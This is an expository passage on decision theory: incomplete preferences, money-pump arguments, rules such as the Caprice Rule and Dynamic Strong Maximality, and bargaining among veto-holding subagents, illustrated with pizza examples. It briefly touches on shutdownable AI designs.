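Souring an option means making it slightly worse in some respect, and sweetening it means making it slightly better. As before, only the pepperoni subagent cares about the cent. The committee therefore prefers pepperoni with more money to pepperoni with less, but has a gap between mushroom and each of the three pepperoni pizzas.

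If the subagents vote on each offer, the pepperoni subagent vetoes the first swap in both trees and the committee keeps its pizza. This works well in the souring tree. In the sweetening tree, vetoing is a dominated strategy, because making both swaps would have given the pepperoni subagent an extra cent and left the mushroom subagent no worse off. The committee misses that gain, though it loses no money to the trader.

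Vetoes give the same protection in any tree where only trades change what the committee has. A short-sighted subagent vetoes any swap that would make it worse off, so its position never gets worse. A subagent that looks ahead can always keep the current pizza by vetoing every later swap, so it won't agree to a series of trades that ends with something worse.

The committee still misses out on the cent even if its subagents look ahead. The pepperoni subagent would give up its pizza briefly if it were sure to get it back along with a cent. But once the committee has the mushroom pizza, the mushroom subagent would veto the swap back. The pepperoni subagent foresees this and refuses the first offer.

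If the subagents vote once on a whole plan and can't reopen it halfway, neither objects to making both swaps, so the committee gets the cent. The loss in the sweetening tree therefore comes from voting offer by offer.

### Forcing and non-forcing pumps

Most of the literature on these trees is about a single agent that plans for itself. A gap between two options usually means that this agent may choose either, whereas a committee with vetoes keeps what it has. The souring tree is therefore more dangerous for the single agent, which may swap pepperoni for mushroom, and then mushroom for pepperoni less a cent. Neither swap goes against a preference, but the agent has paid a cent to end up with the pizza it started with. If it tossed a coin at each offer, it would have a 1/4 chance of losing the cent this way.

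This pump is non-forcing, since the agent could have refused either swap. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson considers it a poor way to make money, because the trader may end up giving away a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one and earning nothing. But he uses the same tree to argue that the agent has to take a precaution:

1. It is irrational to pay for something you knew you could keep for free, so making both swaps is irrational.
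2. If a series of choices is irrational, and the preferences behind it are not, then at least one of the choices must be irrational.
3. The second swap is not irrational. By then the agent can no longer get the free pepperoni pizza, and it has no preference between the two options that remain.
4. The first swap must therefore be irrational. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent actually does later, so the first swap is irrational even if the agent would then have kept the mushroom pizza.

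The precaution is to refuse the first swap, as the pepperoni subagent did with its veto. Refusing protects the agent in the souring tree, but Gustafsson shows that it exposes the agent to a forcing pump in another tree. The agent again starts with pepperoni, and the trader has four offers. Accepting one ends the trading, and refusing all four leaves the agent with its pizza and its money.

| Offer | In exchange for the pepperoni pizza | Cautious agent's response |
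|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pepperoni less 1¢ | Accepts |
| 2 | Pepperoni less 2¢ | May accept or refuse |
| 3 | Mushroom | Accepts |
| 4 | Mushroom less 1¢ | May accept or refuse |

The agent reasons backwards. At offer 4 it has no preference, so it might accept mushroom less a cent. Refusing offer 3 could therefore lead to something worse than the mushroom pizza and can't lead to anything it prefers, so the precaution requires it to accept offer 3. Offer 2 is then a choice between mushroom and pepperoni less two cents, and the agent might take either. Refusing offer 1 could lead to pepperoni less two cents, which is worse than pepperoni less one cent, and can't lead to anything better. So the agent accepts offer 1 and pays a cent for its own pizza.

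A committee that votes on each offer refuses all four. The pepperoni subagent knows it can use its veto again at offer 4, so it can safely refuse the earlier offers. More generally, an agent doesn't need the precaution if it can predict that it will resolve the gaps in its preferences harmlessly.

Gustafsson responds that his argument concerns which choices are rationally permitted, whatever the agent expects to do. If accepting offer 4 would be permissible, the danger counts even if the agent is sure that it will refuse. To escape this argument, we would have to say that accepting offer 4 is irrational because the agent refused an earlier offer. This would violate the principle behind step 3, which he calls decision-tree separability. Under this principle, whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach.

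His argument also assumes that being rational doesn't depend on luck. If preferences would lead to trouble in even one possible situation, he considers them irrational in every situation, however unlikely the troublesome one is. That may be reasonable for a theory of rationality, but predicting what a system will do requires estimating how likely it is to meet a trader who can exploit it. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, acknowledge that money-pump arguments against gaps need more assumptions than the best ones against cycles.

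### Thornley's reply

People discussing artificial intelligence often made a stronger claim, that mathematics had already settled the matter. *Coherence theorems*, an article on the technical explanation website Arbital, says that such theorems broadly show that an agent must be following a dominated strategy if its behaviour doesn't fit a consistent ranking of outcomes.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem cited for this purpose proves that agents must maximise expected utility or follow dominated strategies. The theorems have other subjects:

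- Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and similar ones by Leonard Savage and by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey, identify the preferences that expected utility can represent. They don't mention dominated strategies.
- Dutch book arguments show that someone whose probabilities are inconsistent will accept bets that are certain to lose money overall. They restrict beliefs and not preferences.
- The complete class theorem does connect undominated policies with expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start.

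One critic rightly replied that these theorems are obviously about coherence of some kind, but none of them shows that a preferential gap leads to a loss. Gustafsson's argument does address gaps, though its conclusion depends on premises that one could reject.

Thornley's solution is a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. In the souring tree, an agent that gave up free pepperoni for mushroom will refuse pepperoni that costs a cent. It has no preference between mushroom and the pepperoni that costs a cent, so refusing doesn't go against its preferences.

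He also proves that the policy never requires the agent to act against a preference. He assumes that its strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose it can take X now or go on to a choice between Y and Z:

1. The agent goes on only if at least one of Y and Z is not worse than X.
2. Suppose the policy then conflicted with a preference. It would have to forbid one of them, say Y, for being worse than X, and leave only Z, although the agent prefers Y to Z.
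3. By transitivity, Z would also be worse than X. Both options would then be worse than X, which contradicts the first step.

The proof extends to longer trees. If strict preferences are transitive, any finite set of outcomes includes at least one that is not worse than any other. An agent that aims for such an outcome can follow the policy through the whole tree without going against a preference.

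Gustafsson considers a similar idea, that an agent sticks to its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. He grants that his pump would fail if rationality required this, but he doesn't think it does. The agent in the souring tree once had a reason to avoid pepperoni less a cent, because it could have had pepperoni for free. After the first swap that option is gone, and he regards it as a sunk cost. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a post by one of his readers, objects that he gives the agent no memory. His forcing pumps do let the agent look ahead, but separability prevents it from treating what it remembers about refused offers as a reason.

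These positions are partly compatible because they address different questions. Gustafsson asks whether breaking the policy is irrational, and Thornley asks whether capable agents will have complete preferences. Even if breaking the policy isn't irrational, an agent has good reason to adopt it, since it prevents losses and never conflicts with what the agent wants.

### The Caprice Rule

Under Thornley's policy, only options the agent has already turned down can restrict its choices, so the policy doesn't help in the sweetening tree. An agent that keeps its pepperoni pizza at the first offer complies with the policy, even though it could have had the same pizza plus a cent.

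Under the Caprice Rule, the agent must not follow a series of trades if another available series leads to an outcome it prefers. In the sweetening tree, making both swaps leads to pepperoni plus a cent, which the agent prefers to pepperoni alone, so it must make the first swap. It may then keep the mushroom pizza or swap again.

These are the possible outcomes under each rule:

| Rule | Souring tree | Sweetening tree |
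|---|---|---|
| Vetoes on each offer | Pepperoni | Pepperoni |
| Vetoes on a binding plan | Pepperoni | Pepperoni plus 1¢ |
| Either choice allowed across a gap | Pepperoni, mushroom or pepperoni less 1¢ | Pepperoni, mushroom or pepperoni plus 1¢ |
| Never worse than something turned down | Pepperoni or mushroom | Pepperoni, mushroom or pepperoni plus 1¢ |
| Caprice Rule | Pepperoni or mushroom | Mushroom or pepperoni plus 1¢ |

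No rule can pass the sweetening tree and also keep what it has at every gap, because the agent can get the extra cent only by first switching to the mushroom pizza. The Caprice Rule passes by letting the agent cross the gap. It also lets the agent stop there, which would leave the pepperoni subagent worse off than at the start. This is not a problem for a single agent with no preference between the two pizzas, but it is for a committee that started with pepperoni. The rule protects the committee as a whole from dominated strategies, but it doesn't protect each member as a veto does.

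### Dynamic Strong Maximality

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) develops a rule of this kind that also covers chance events. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing pump works on it, and opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain in a non-forcing pump. A committee that votes offer by offer is unexploitable, but the sweetening tree shows that it isn't opportunistic.

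His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, works as follows:

1. List the plans that are still available. A plan specifies what to do at every later choice, whatever chance events occur.
2. Remove every plan that is worse than another.
3. Remove every remaining plan that the agent ranks exactly equal to a removed one, and repeat until no more can go.
4. Among the plans that are left, remove any that was a less acceptable choice than another of them at an earlier point in the tree.
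5. Follow any plan that remains.

Step 3 matters because Petersen doesn't require full transitivity, only that no chain of weak preferences containing a strict one leads back to its start. Suppose an agent prefers pepperoni plus a cent to pepperoni and ranks pepperoni and olives exactly equal, but has a gap between olives and pepperoni plus a cent. If all three are available, step 2 removes pepperoni, and step 3 removes olives because the agent considers them no better than something it has rejected.

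Step 4 prevents the loss in the souring tree. After the first swap, the agent can keep mushroom or take pepperoni less a cent, and neither is worse than the other. But at the start, the plan that led to pepperoni less a cent was worse than keeping pepperoni, while the plan to keep mushroom was not worse than any alternative. The agent therefore keeps mushroom. The rule also protects the agent against Gustafsson's four offers. An agent that refuses the mushroom pizza at offer 3 won't accept mushroom less a cent at offer 4, so it has no reason to pay at offer 1.

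Petersen proves separate results for different ways of planning, because decision theorists don't agree on which is right:

| Type of agent | How it plans | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Considers each offer as if it were the last | With no chance events, immune to forcing pumps even without step 4 |
| Naive | Picks an acceptable plan at each point, without asking whether it will stick to it | Opportunistic if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards |
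| Sophisticated | Predicts its later choices and works backwards | Opportunistic even if the probability does depend on those plans |
| Resolute | Picks a plan at the start and follows it | Opportunistic by construction |

The probability of an event might depend on later plans if, for example, somebody predicts what the agent will do and acts on the prediction. For naive and sophisticated agents, the proofs show that a plan acceptable now remains acceptable as the agent follows it, and that any plan acceptable later was acceptable before. A sophisticated agent needs step 4 because, as Petersen shows, working backwards without it can still lead to a dominated outcome.

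These results assume that the agent's preferences don't change and that a single planner makes every choice. The pizza subagents could follow the rule if they handed all their decisions to a planner who knew both their rankings. If they kept a veto on each offer, they couldn't, because the rule requires the first swap in the sweetening tree and the pepperoni subagent would refuse it.

### Trammelling

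An agent that remembers what it has turned down might gradually lose the gaps in its preferences and come to act as if they were complete, a worry called trammelling. Suppose it has a mushroom pizza and turns down pepperoni plus $5, without knowing what offers will follow. It can then no longer accept pepperoni with less than $5. If it later turns down pepperoni plus $10, the minimum rises to $10. In this example the gap shrinks but doesn't close, since the agent may still choose either mushroom or pepperoni plus $10.

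In a section written with Eric Chen, Petersen argues that his rule causes no trammelling if the agent knows the whole tree. They compare the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but it could just as well have gone to the water.

Trammelling can happen if the agent doesn't know the tree. Suppose it sees only the first offer of the souring tree, swaps pepperoni for mushroom, and then discovers that it can swap mushroom for pepperoni less a cent. To avoid a dominated outcome it has to refuse, although it has no preference between the two. Petersen proves two limits, for trees without chance events:

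- If the newly discovered choices lead only to outcomes the agent already knew were available, there is no trammelling.
- If there are new outcomes, sort all outcomes into classes, so that the agent can compare any two in the same class but no two in different classes. The number of outcomes between which its choice is sure to stay free is at least the number of classes.

For example, pepperoni pizzas with different sums of money might form one class and mushroom pizzas another. The agent can choose freely between the best pizza in each class when both are available, no matter how often it discovers new offers.

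The second limit applies to fewer committees than it seems to, because it assumes that if the agent can compare X with Y, and Y with Z, it can also compare X with Z. The original four pizzas violate this assumption, since the committee can compare plain cheese with both pepperoni and mushroom but can't compare those two with each other. The same problem arises whenever every subagent ranks the same outcome last. Petersen has a further result that doesn't use classes, but it covers an outcome only if the agent prefers no other outcome to it. If the agent has preferences about the pizza with both toppings, the result doesn't cover pepperoni or mushroom.

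### Whether the gaps survive in behaviour

Wentworth objected that Petersen's rule merely moves the trammelling to the first step, because the agent picks a plan at the start, perhaps at random, and then acts as if it had complete preferences that favoured this plan. Petersen replied that the plans the agent could choose at the start are what matter.

In a tree without chance events, Wentworth is right about any single run. If an outcome survives Petersen's rule, some complete ranking fits the agent's preferences and puts that outcome first among those available. An observer who sees only one run therefore can't distinguish the agent from one with complete preferences.

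Several choices can distinguish an agent with a preference gap from one with complete preferences. Suppose an agent choosing from mushroom, pepperoni and pepperoni plus a cent sometimes picks mushroom and sometimes pepperoni plus a cent. If its preferences are complete, it must rank those two equally. It would then always pick mushroom plus a cent from a menu of mushroom, mushroom plus a cent and pepperoni plus a cent. An agent with a gap between mushroom and pepperoni might still pick pepperoni plus a cent.

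A related objection is that policies like Thornley's amount to a change of preferences, because an agent that has traded pepperoni for mushroom then refuses pepperoni less a cent, as if it preferred mushroom. But the agent could still keep its mushroom pizza or swap it for either pepperoni or pepperoni plus a cent. And if someone offered it a choice between mushroom and pepperoni less a cent without any earlier trades, it could take either.

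Whether this counts as a change in preferences depends again on what a preference is. The agent's judgement of the two pizzas doesn't change, but its dispositions to choose now depend on its history, and some of the gaps in them have closed. This matters because Gustafsson argues that if an agent has to replace its preferences to escape exploitation, the original ones still look irrational.

A third objection is that an agent with complete preferences would be just as capable and simpler to build. It could value the two toppings equally, add up the money, and pass both trees without remembering anything, whereas an agent with gaps in its preferences has to keep track of its plan or of what it has turned down. In a tree without chance events, any single result of Petersen's rule would also suit some agent with complete preferences, so gaps don't help an agent get better outcomes there. The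 reason for having them must be that the agent has no rate of exchange between the toppings, or that a designer doesn't want it to have one. Some proposals for AI systems that let people shut them down depend on such gaps.

We also can't relabel a gap as a tie, because the extra cent would then have to be worth nothing. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) analyse arguments that use small changes like this to reveal incomplete preferences. They conclude that such arguments need not reveal a problem for rational choice, and arguably reveal one only if the preferences are complete.

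### A toy coherence theorem

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A simple toy coherence theorem*, reply to doubts about coherence arguments with a deliberately simple case. A system moves between states for a fixed number of steps. Each action leads to exactly one next state, and only the final state has value. If all final states are equally valuable, every policy is optimal. Wentworth and Lorell prove that some policies are optimal only in this trivial case.

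For example, suppose the system can move from any state to any other, and its policy is always to stay where it is. If it starts with pepperoni, staying is optimal only if no pizza is better than pepperoni. The same is true of every other pizza, so the policy is optimal only if all the pizzas have the same value.

A committee with vetoes keeps its current option whenever it has a gap, so the theorem applies directly to it. In the sweetening tree, its refusal to trade is optimal only if pepperoni plus a cent is worth no more than pepperoni. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule or Dynamic Strong Maximality ends up with mushroom or with pepperoni plus a cent, and either outcome is optimal under some values on which the extra cent is a gain. The theorem is therefore a stronger objection to voting on each offer separately than to having gaps.

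A reader of *A simple toy coherence theorem* objected that such results are true but almost empty, because many different systems can be described as maximising some utility function. The reader thought people slide from this harmless description to the claim that a system will look like a utility maximiser on the inside. The theorem does rule out some behaviour, such as the committee's refusal, but only because it leaves the history of offers out of the final state. If the final state included that history, a committee could value not having given up its pepperoni, and its refusal would be optimal.

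### Gambles between unranked outcomes

Chance creates another problem, which doesn't arise in either tree. Suppose a coin toss will decide which pizza the subagents get, and they must choose between two tickets. Each extra cent goes to the subagent that gets its topping.

| Ticket | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Pepperoni | Mushroom |
| Sweetened | Mushroom plus 1¢ | Pepperoni plus 1¢ |

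Two plausible principles conflict in this case, which philosophers call opaque sweetening. According to stochastic dominance, an agent should prefer one gamble to another if it gives the same chances of outcomes the agent likes better. The sweetened ticket gives the same chances of each topping and always adds a cent, so the agent should prefer it. According to statewise maximality, an agent need not prefer a gamble if the agent is certain that it won't prefer the result. If the coin lands heads, the agent will have no preference between pepperoni and mushroom plus a cent, and it will also have no preference between the results if the coin lands tails. So it need not prefer the sweetened ticket.

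Francis and Gustafsson defend stochastic dominance. The case for the other principle is partly that we should defer to what we would think if we knew everything. They reply that we shouldn't always do so. Suppose one ticket pays an extra dollar on heads and another pays it on tails. You know you will prefer one of them once the coin has landed, but you should still be indifferent now.

Their positive argument considers whether an agent minds which side of a fair coin brings which outcome:

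1. An agent shouldn't mind whether heads brings an apple and tails brings poison, or the reverse, since the apple is better in every respect. The same is true of an orange and poison.
2. If the agent's preferences are transitive, and it ignores events in which two gambles have the same result, then it also shouldn't mind which side brings the apple and which the orange.
3. So it should be indifferent between the plain ticket and a plain ticket with the two sides reversed.
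4. The sweetened ticket is better than the reversed ticket whichever way the coin lands, so by transitivity it is better than the plain ticket.

If a committee of expected-utility maximisers votes before the toss, it will exchange the plain ticket for the sweetened one. Each subagent has a 1/2 chance of its topping with either ticket, and the sweetened one adds a 1/2 chance of a cent. If the committee votes after the toss, the subagent that already has its topping vetoes exchanging the plain ticket's result for the sweetened ticket's. The committee can therefore lose by waiting for information.

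A committee can unanimously prefer an option to a gamble without unanimously preferring it to either of the gamble's possible results. Francis and Gustafsson describe a choice between two jobs. One pays $160,000 a year with 35 days' holiday. The other is equally likely to pay $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. If one subagent cared only about money, the other cared only about holidays, and each valued what it cared about in proportion to the amount, both would choose the first job over the gamble. But the money subagent would veto swapping the first job for the $100,000 result, and the holiday subagent would veto the reverse swap. For the $200,000 result, the holiday subagent would veto the swap and the money subagent would veto its reverse.

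The way an agent handles gaps under risk can also make it exploitable. Suppose it compares gambles one event at a time and treats any event in which it has no preference as neutral. It then prefers one gamble to another if the first is better in some event and worse in none. Francis and Gustafsson show that this rule produces a cycle. In their example, adapted here to the pizzas, three events each have a probability of 1/3:

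| Gamble | First event | Second event | Third event |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | Pepperoni plus 1¢ | Mushroom | Pepperoni |
| G₂ | Pepperoni | Pepperoni plus 1¢ | Mushroom |
| G₃ | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Pepperoni plus 1¢ |

The agent prefers G₁ to G₂ because of the first event, G₂ to G₃ because of the second, and G₃ to G₁ because of the third. In every other comparison, one pizza has pepperoni and the other has mushrooms, so the agent has no preference. A trader could charge it almost a cent for each swap, as long as the fee didn't make the agent prefer one topping to the other in those comparisons.

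The two pizza subagents would not pay for any of these swaps. Each gamble gives the same chances of the same three pizzas, so subagents that maximise expected utility are indifferent between the gambles. An agent can therefore have preferences over pizzas that contain no cycles and fit a committee with vetoes, yet still be easy to exploit because of its rule for choosing between gambles.

Some people may have both gaps and cycles in their preferences from the start. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports an experiment on choice under uncertainty in which incomplete and intransitive preferences appeared together. Most theories drop only completeness or only transitivity. A theory could consistently drop both, but according to *Ever since Ellsberg*, nobody has yet developed or tested one in the form shared by the standard models of risk. The protective rules above wouldn't help an agent whose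 strict preferences form a cycle. If its only available plans led to G₁, G₂ and G₃, Dynamic Strong Maximality would rule out all of them.

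## Bargaining arguments: would subagents contract their vetoes away?

A committee that votes on each offer misses the extra cent in the sweetening tree because its members can't bind themselves to a plan. If they could, they might give up some vetoes in exchange for others. Wentworth's 2019 argument left out this possibility. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later persuaded him that it mattered, and in *Why Not Subagents?* Wentworth and Lorell reverse the earlier conclusion. They argue that subagents who can make contracts will tend to complete their joint preferences, so the group becomes a single utility maximiser.

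### John and David's contract

John and David order pizza together, and either can veto a swap. Both like sausage best and plain cheese least. They disagree about the toppings in between:

| Pizza | Utility to John | Utility to David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. Their joint preferences are strongly incomplete because they don't rank anchovy against either of the other two.

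Suppose they start with mushroom with probability ¼ and anchovy with probability ¾. They then get one offer, anchovy if they have mushroom and pepperoni if they have anchovy. If they keep their vetoes, John expects ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 1 = 1.25 and David expects ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 3 = 2.5.

In the simplest contract, John and David each waive the veto that blocks the other. David would refuse it, because he would lose his anchovies three times as often as he gained them. Wentworth and Lorell propose drawing lots when the contract is signed. John always waives his veto, and David waives his only if the draw goes against him, which happens with probability 1/3.

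| Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John expects | David expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Both always waive | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| John always waives, David with probability 1/3 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1.5 | 2.75 |

The last contract leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged and replaces every mushroom pizza with a pepperoni one. This benefits both subagents however strongly they feel about anchovies, so they can agree to it without comparing utilities.

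Other contracts would also work. If David waives his veto with probability q, John gains 1.5q − 0.25 and David gains 0.5 − 0.75q. Both gain whenever q is between 1/6 and 2/3.

### The general argument

The same method applies to any three options A, B and C if the group prefers B to A and has no preference between C and either of them:

1. Add a preference for C over A with some probability, and a preference for B over C with some other probability.
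2. Raising the first probability makes C more common, and raising the second makes it less common.
3. Start with both probabilities at 1. If C is now rarer than it was originally, lower the second probability until C is as common as before. If C is more common, lower the first instead.
4. The only remaining change is that the group ends up with B in some cases where it would have had A.

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, because there is always some contract that every subagent would sign. Preferences that are not strongly incomplete fit a utility function with ties. So if the subagents keep signing contracts until no further contract would help, they end up as a utility maximiser, unless the bargaining fails.

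A single contract may not make the group's preferences complete. If the draw lets David keep his veto, the group prefers both anchovy and pepperoni to mushroom but still has a preference gap between anchovy and pepperoni. A utility function can represent this until someone adds a cent to one of the pizzas, which makes the preferences strongly incomplete again and calls for another contract. One reader also noticed that if both offers can arrive in the same run, the group will often accept anchovy and then refuse pepperoni, and so miss a possible gain. Wentworth and Lorell replied that they had tried only to show that an improvement exists, not to find the best contract.

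The argument also changes Wentworth's view of markets. If a market has gaps in its preferences, somebody could design a contract that benefits all the traders and keep a share of the gain. If such contracts already exist, the market behaves like one agent. Economists have long known a related result, that competitive trade leads to an outcome that maximises some weighted sum of the traders' utilities if they share the same beliefs and can insure against every event. However, the weights depend on what each trader owns and on the prices, so the same sum may not predict what the market would do at other prices. Real markets also lack many of the kinds of insurance that the result assumes.

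### Who looks ahead

John and David have to look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, which Wentworth and Lorell call "inconsistent myopia". If they also looked ahead while trading, they might accept a pizza they disliked to exchange it later. For example, if many vegetarians were offering sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, both would want a mushroom pizza, and its value to them would fall as the time for trading ran out. A fixed ranking of toppings would then not be enough, and the contract would need to cover what to do at each stage. Wentworth and Lorell also suggest that a designer, or a process like evolution, could do the looking ahead by shaping the preferences of an agent that is short-sighted when it trades.

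Thornley responded that an agent that looks ahead can collect the gain without a contract by following the Caprice Rule, while an agent that doesn't look ahead never notices the gain it missed and so has no reason to change. He accepts that a far-sighted designer might want to complete a short-sighted agent's preferences. But people usually draw a stronger conclusion from coherence arguments, that capable agents will complete their own preferences.

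The dilemma works well for a single planner whose preferences have gaps. It works less well for subagents that actually hold vetoes, because they would first need a contract to follow the Caprice Rule.

Thornley also describes a case in which even a far-sighted designer gains nothing. Two trees are equally likely, and both begin with a choice between pepperoni and mushroom:

- In one, an agent that chooses mushroom can then swap it for pepperoni plus a cent, so choosing pepperoni is a mistake.
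- In the other, an agent that chooses pepperoni can then swap it for mushroom plus a cent, so choosing mushroom is a mistake.

If the agent chooses pepperoni with probability p, its chance of a mistake is ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½. Committing it to one topping changes p but not the chance of a mistake. If the first tree had a probability of 0.6, committing the agent to mushroom would reduce its chance of a mistake to 0.4. That commitment would also change how often the agent got each topping, and the designer might care more about that.

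This calculation assumes that p is the same in both trees. Suppose a committee with vetoes starts with pepperoni in the first tree and mushroom in the second. It keeps what it has and misses the cent in both trees. A contract to accept both swaps in the first tree would earn the cent half the time without making any subagent worse off. Whether precommitment helps therefore depends on what the committee starts with as well as on which offers are likely.

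### Keeping the agreement

The general argument works only if both swaps are sometimes offered. If nobody ever exchanges anchovy for pepperoni, John gets nothing in return for giving up his veto. This is often the case when outcomes are irreversible. A reader imagined John and David as castaways waiting for a boat that can take only one of them. Neither would agree to let the other go, and the reader expected them to fight.

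Before the boat arrives, both would do better to draw lots than to risk a fight in which either might die. But after the draw, the loser has nothing to gain by keeping his word. The pizza contract has the same weakness. In any one run, only one party has to give something up, and he gets nothing back. If they start with mushroom, John has to accept a pizza he likes less, and no later offer will make up for it.

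Subagents within one mind can't ask a court to enforce their contracts. In the post *Coalitional agency*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo considers what else could make such agreements binding. If an agent breaks the promises of its past self, it has little reason to expect its future self to keep the promises it makes now. An agent might therefore keep old promises in order to be able to make new ones. Ngo treats this as a possibility that still needs a proper theory. A designer could solve the problem more simply by building in veto waivers that the subagents can't revoke.

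### Private information and different beliefs

Contracts are also harder to reach when each side has private information. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of an item, and who can't be sure that the buyer's is higher. They proved in 1983 that no voluntary procedure without outside money can ensure a trade whenever one would benefit both sides. If each valuation is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the best procedure produces a trade only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, and it captures 27/32 of the possible gains.

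John and David can partly avoid this problem. The contract that keeps the chance of anchovy constant depends only on their rankings, so David can't improve his terms by exaggerating how much he dislikes pepperoni. But each must be sure that the other prefers pepperoni to mushroom, or they may fail to sign a contract that would have helped them both.

They must also agree about which offers are likely. Suppose John thinks the chance of starting with mushroom is 1/2, while David thinks it is 1/6. John gains only if David waives his veto more than half as often as John does, but David gains only if he waives it less than two-fifths as often as John does, so no contract of this kind suits both.

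Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might help, because people who disagree about the odds can usually find a bet that each expects to win. But such bets lead to the shifting weights that Critch and Russell described, so the group doesn't follow the same utility function in every outcome. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) cites a related theorem by the economist Philippe Mongin. A group whose members differ in beliefs as well as tastes generally can't both respect their unanimous preferences and maximise expected utility with one set of beliefs.

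### Threats

John and David still have to choose q. John would like it to be close to 2/3, and David close to 1/6. A common way to predict or recommend a compromise is the Nash bargain, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. If d₁ and d₂ are what the two parties get when talks fail, called the disagreement point, the Nash bargain maximises

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

For this contract, that means maximising (1.5q − 0.25)(0.5 − 0.75q), which gives q = 5/12.

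Since the bargain depends on the disagreement point, a subagent can gain by making disagreement worse for the other side. The retaliation in the earlier pizza examples may serve this purpose. Suppose the original two pizza subagents hold a pepperoni pizza. The available pizzas are pepperoni, mushroom and cheese, and the subagents can agree on a lottery over these three.

If the mushroom subagent can't retaliate, disagreement leaves them with pepperoni. Any chance of mushroom would make the pepperoni subagent worse off, so they keep pepperoni for certain. If the mushroom subagent can credibly threaten to scrape off the pepperoni unless it gets a deal, disagreement instead means plain cheese, which is worth 0 to both. The Nash bargain then maximises x(1 − x), where x is the chance of pepperoni, so they settle on an even lottery. The threat moves half a unit of expected utility from the pepperoni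 subagent to the mushroom subagent, even though carrying it out would hurt the pepperoni subagent without benefiting the mushroom subagent.

If John and David would get cheese unless they agreed, their contract would change too. With a disagreement point of 0 for both, the Nash bargain is for both of them always to waive their vetoes. David would otherwise refuse this contract, which leaves him with 2.25 instead of 2.5. Wentworth and Lorell's claim that every contract benefits every subagent holds only if the alternative to signing is to carry on as before.

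*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* describes an AI system whose subagents negotiate and can each veto any action. A reader objected that each of n subagents could threaten to veto everything unless it received a 1/n share of the benefits. Wentworth expects the subagents to combine into an expected-utility maximiser. But the subagents disagree about whether anyone will press the system's shutdown button, so the probability that the whole system assigns to this would mostly reflect their bargaining power rather than the evidence.

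*Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn’t solve the Shutdown Problem* interprets a subagent's bargaining power in a generalised Nash bargain as the probability of ending up with that subagent's utility function. In the pizza example, if the pepperoni subagent has power a and the mushroom subagent has 1 − a, the bargain maximises xᵃ(1 − x)¹⁻ᵃ, so the best x is a.

The two subagents may make conflicting commitments. If the pepperoni subagent has committed to never accepting a lottery and the mushroom subagent has committed to retaliating if there isn't one, they end up with cheese. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which studies conflict between AI systems, works on agreements that would make such failures less harmful without changing anyone's bargaining power, which it calls safe Pareto improvements. For example, the subagents could agree that if talks fail, they will get pepperoni with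 probability 0.1, mushroom with probability 0.1 and cheese otherwise. Each subagent's expected utility after a failure is then 0.1 instead of 0, and the Nash bargain is still an even lottery.

### Whether a group can prefer a coin toss

The even lottery conflicts with Wentworth and Lorell's conclusion that bargaining produces a utility maximiser. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, gives the example of an arbitrator who must award an indivisible item to one of two people. Under the Nash bargain, the arbitrator tosses a coin instead of choosing a winner. An expected-utility maximiser values the toss at the average of the two awards' values, which can't be higher than both. It might toss a coin if it is indifferent between the awards, but it can't strictly prefer the toss to both of them.

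Peitler thinks fairness is a poor reason to give up expected utility here. If people like a public coin toss because they care about how they are treated, their utilities should treat the toss as a different outcome from a silent award. A toss also prevents an arbitrator from favouring a friend, but this is irrelevant if we assume the arbitrator is unbiased.

His alternative rescales each person's utility so that disagreement is worth 0 and their best available outcome is worth 1, then maximises the sum. Under this rule, pepperoni, mushroom and every lottery between them tie for the pizza subagents after a threat of cheese. Peitler and Schlag develop a similar rule in which each person's worst option on the menu is worth 0. On any one menu the group maximises expected utility, but its ranking can change when the menu does. For example, John and David's rescaled utilities sum to 1.5 for pepperoni,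 1 for anchovy and 0.5 for mushroom. If mushroom becomes unavailable, their utilities are rescaled and pepperoni and anchovy tie.

In *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*, Scott Garrabrant accepts the preference for a coin toss and rejects the independence axiom instead. He describes a married couple choosing a city, where Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would like much more than either city and which Alice likes as much as Boston. If the job were not a possibility, they would choose Boston, because Bob's preference is stronger. But since Bob already has a good chance of getting what he wants, they decide to go to Atlanta if the job falls through.

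Garrabrant's rule ranks gambles by a geometric mean of expected utilities. With equal weights, this gives the same ranking as multiplying Alice's expected utility by Bob's. These illustrative numbers fit the story:

| Plan | Alice expects | Bob expects | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Boston | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
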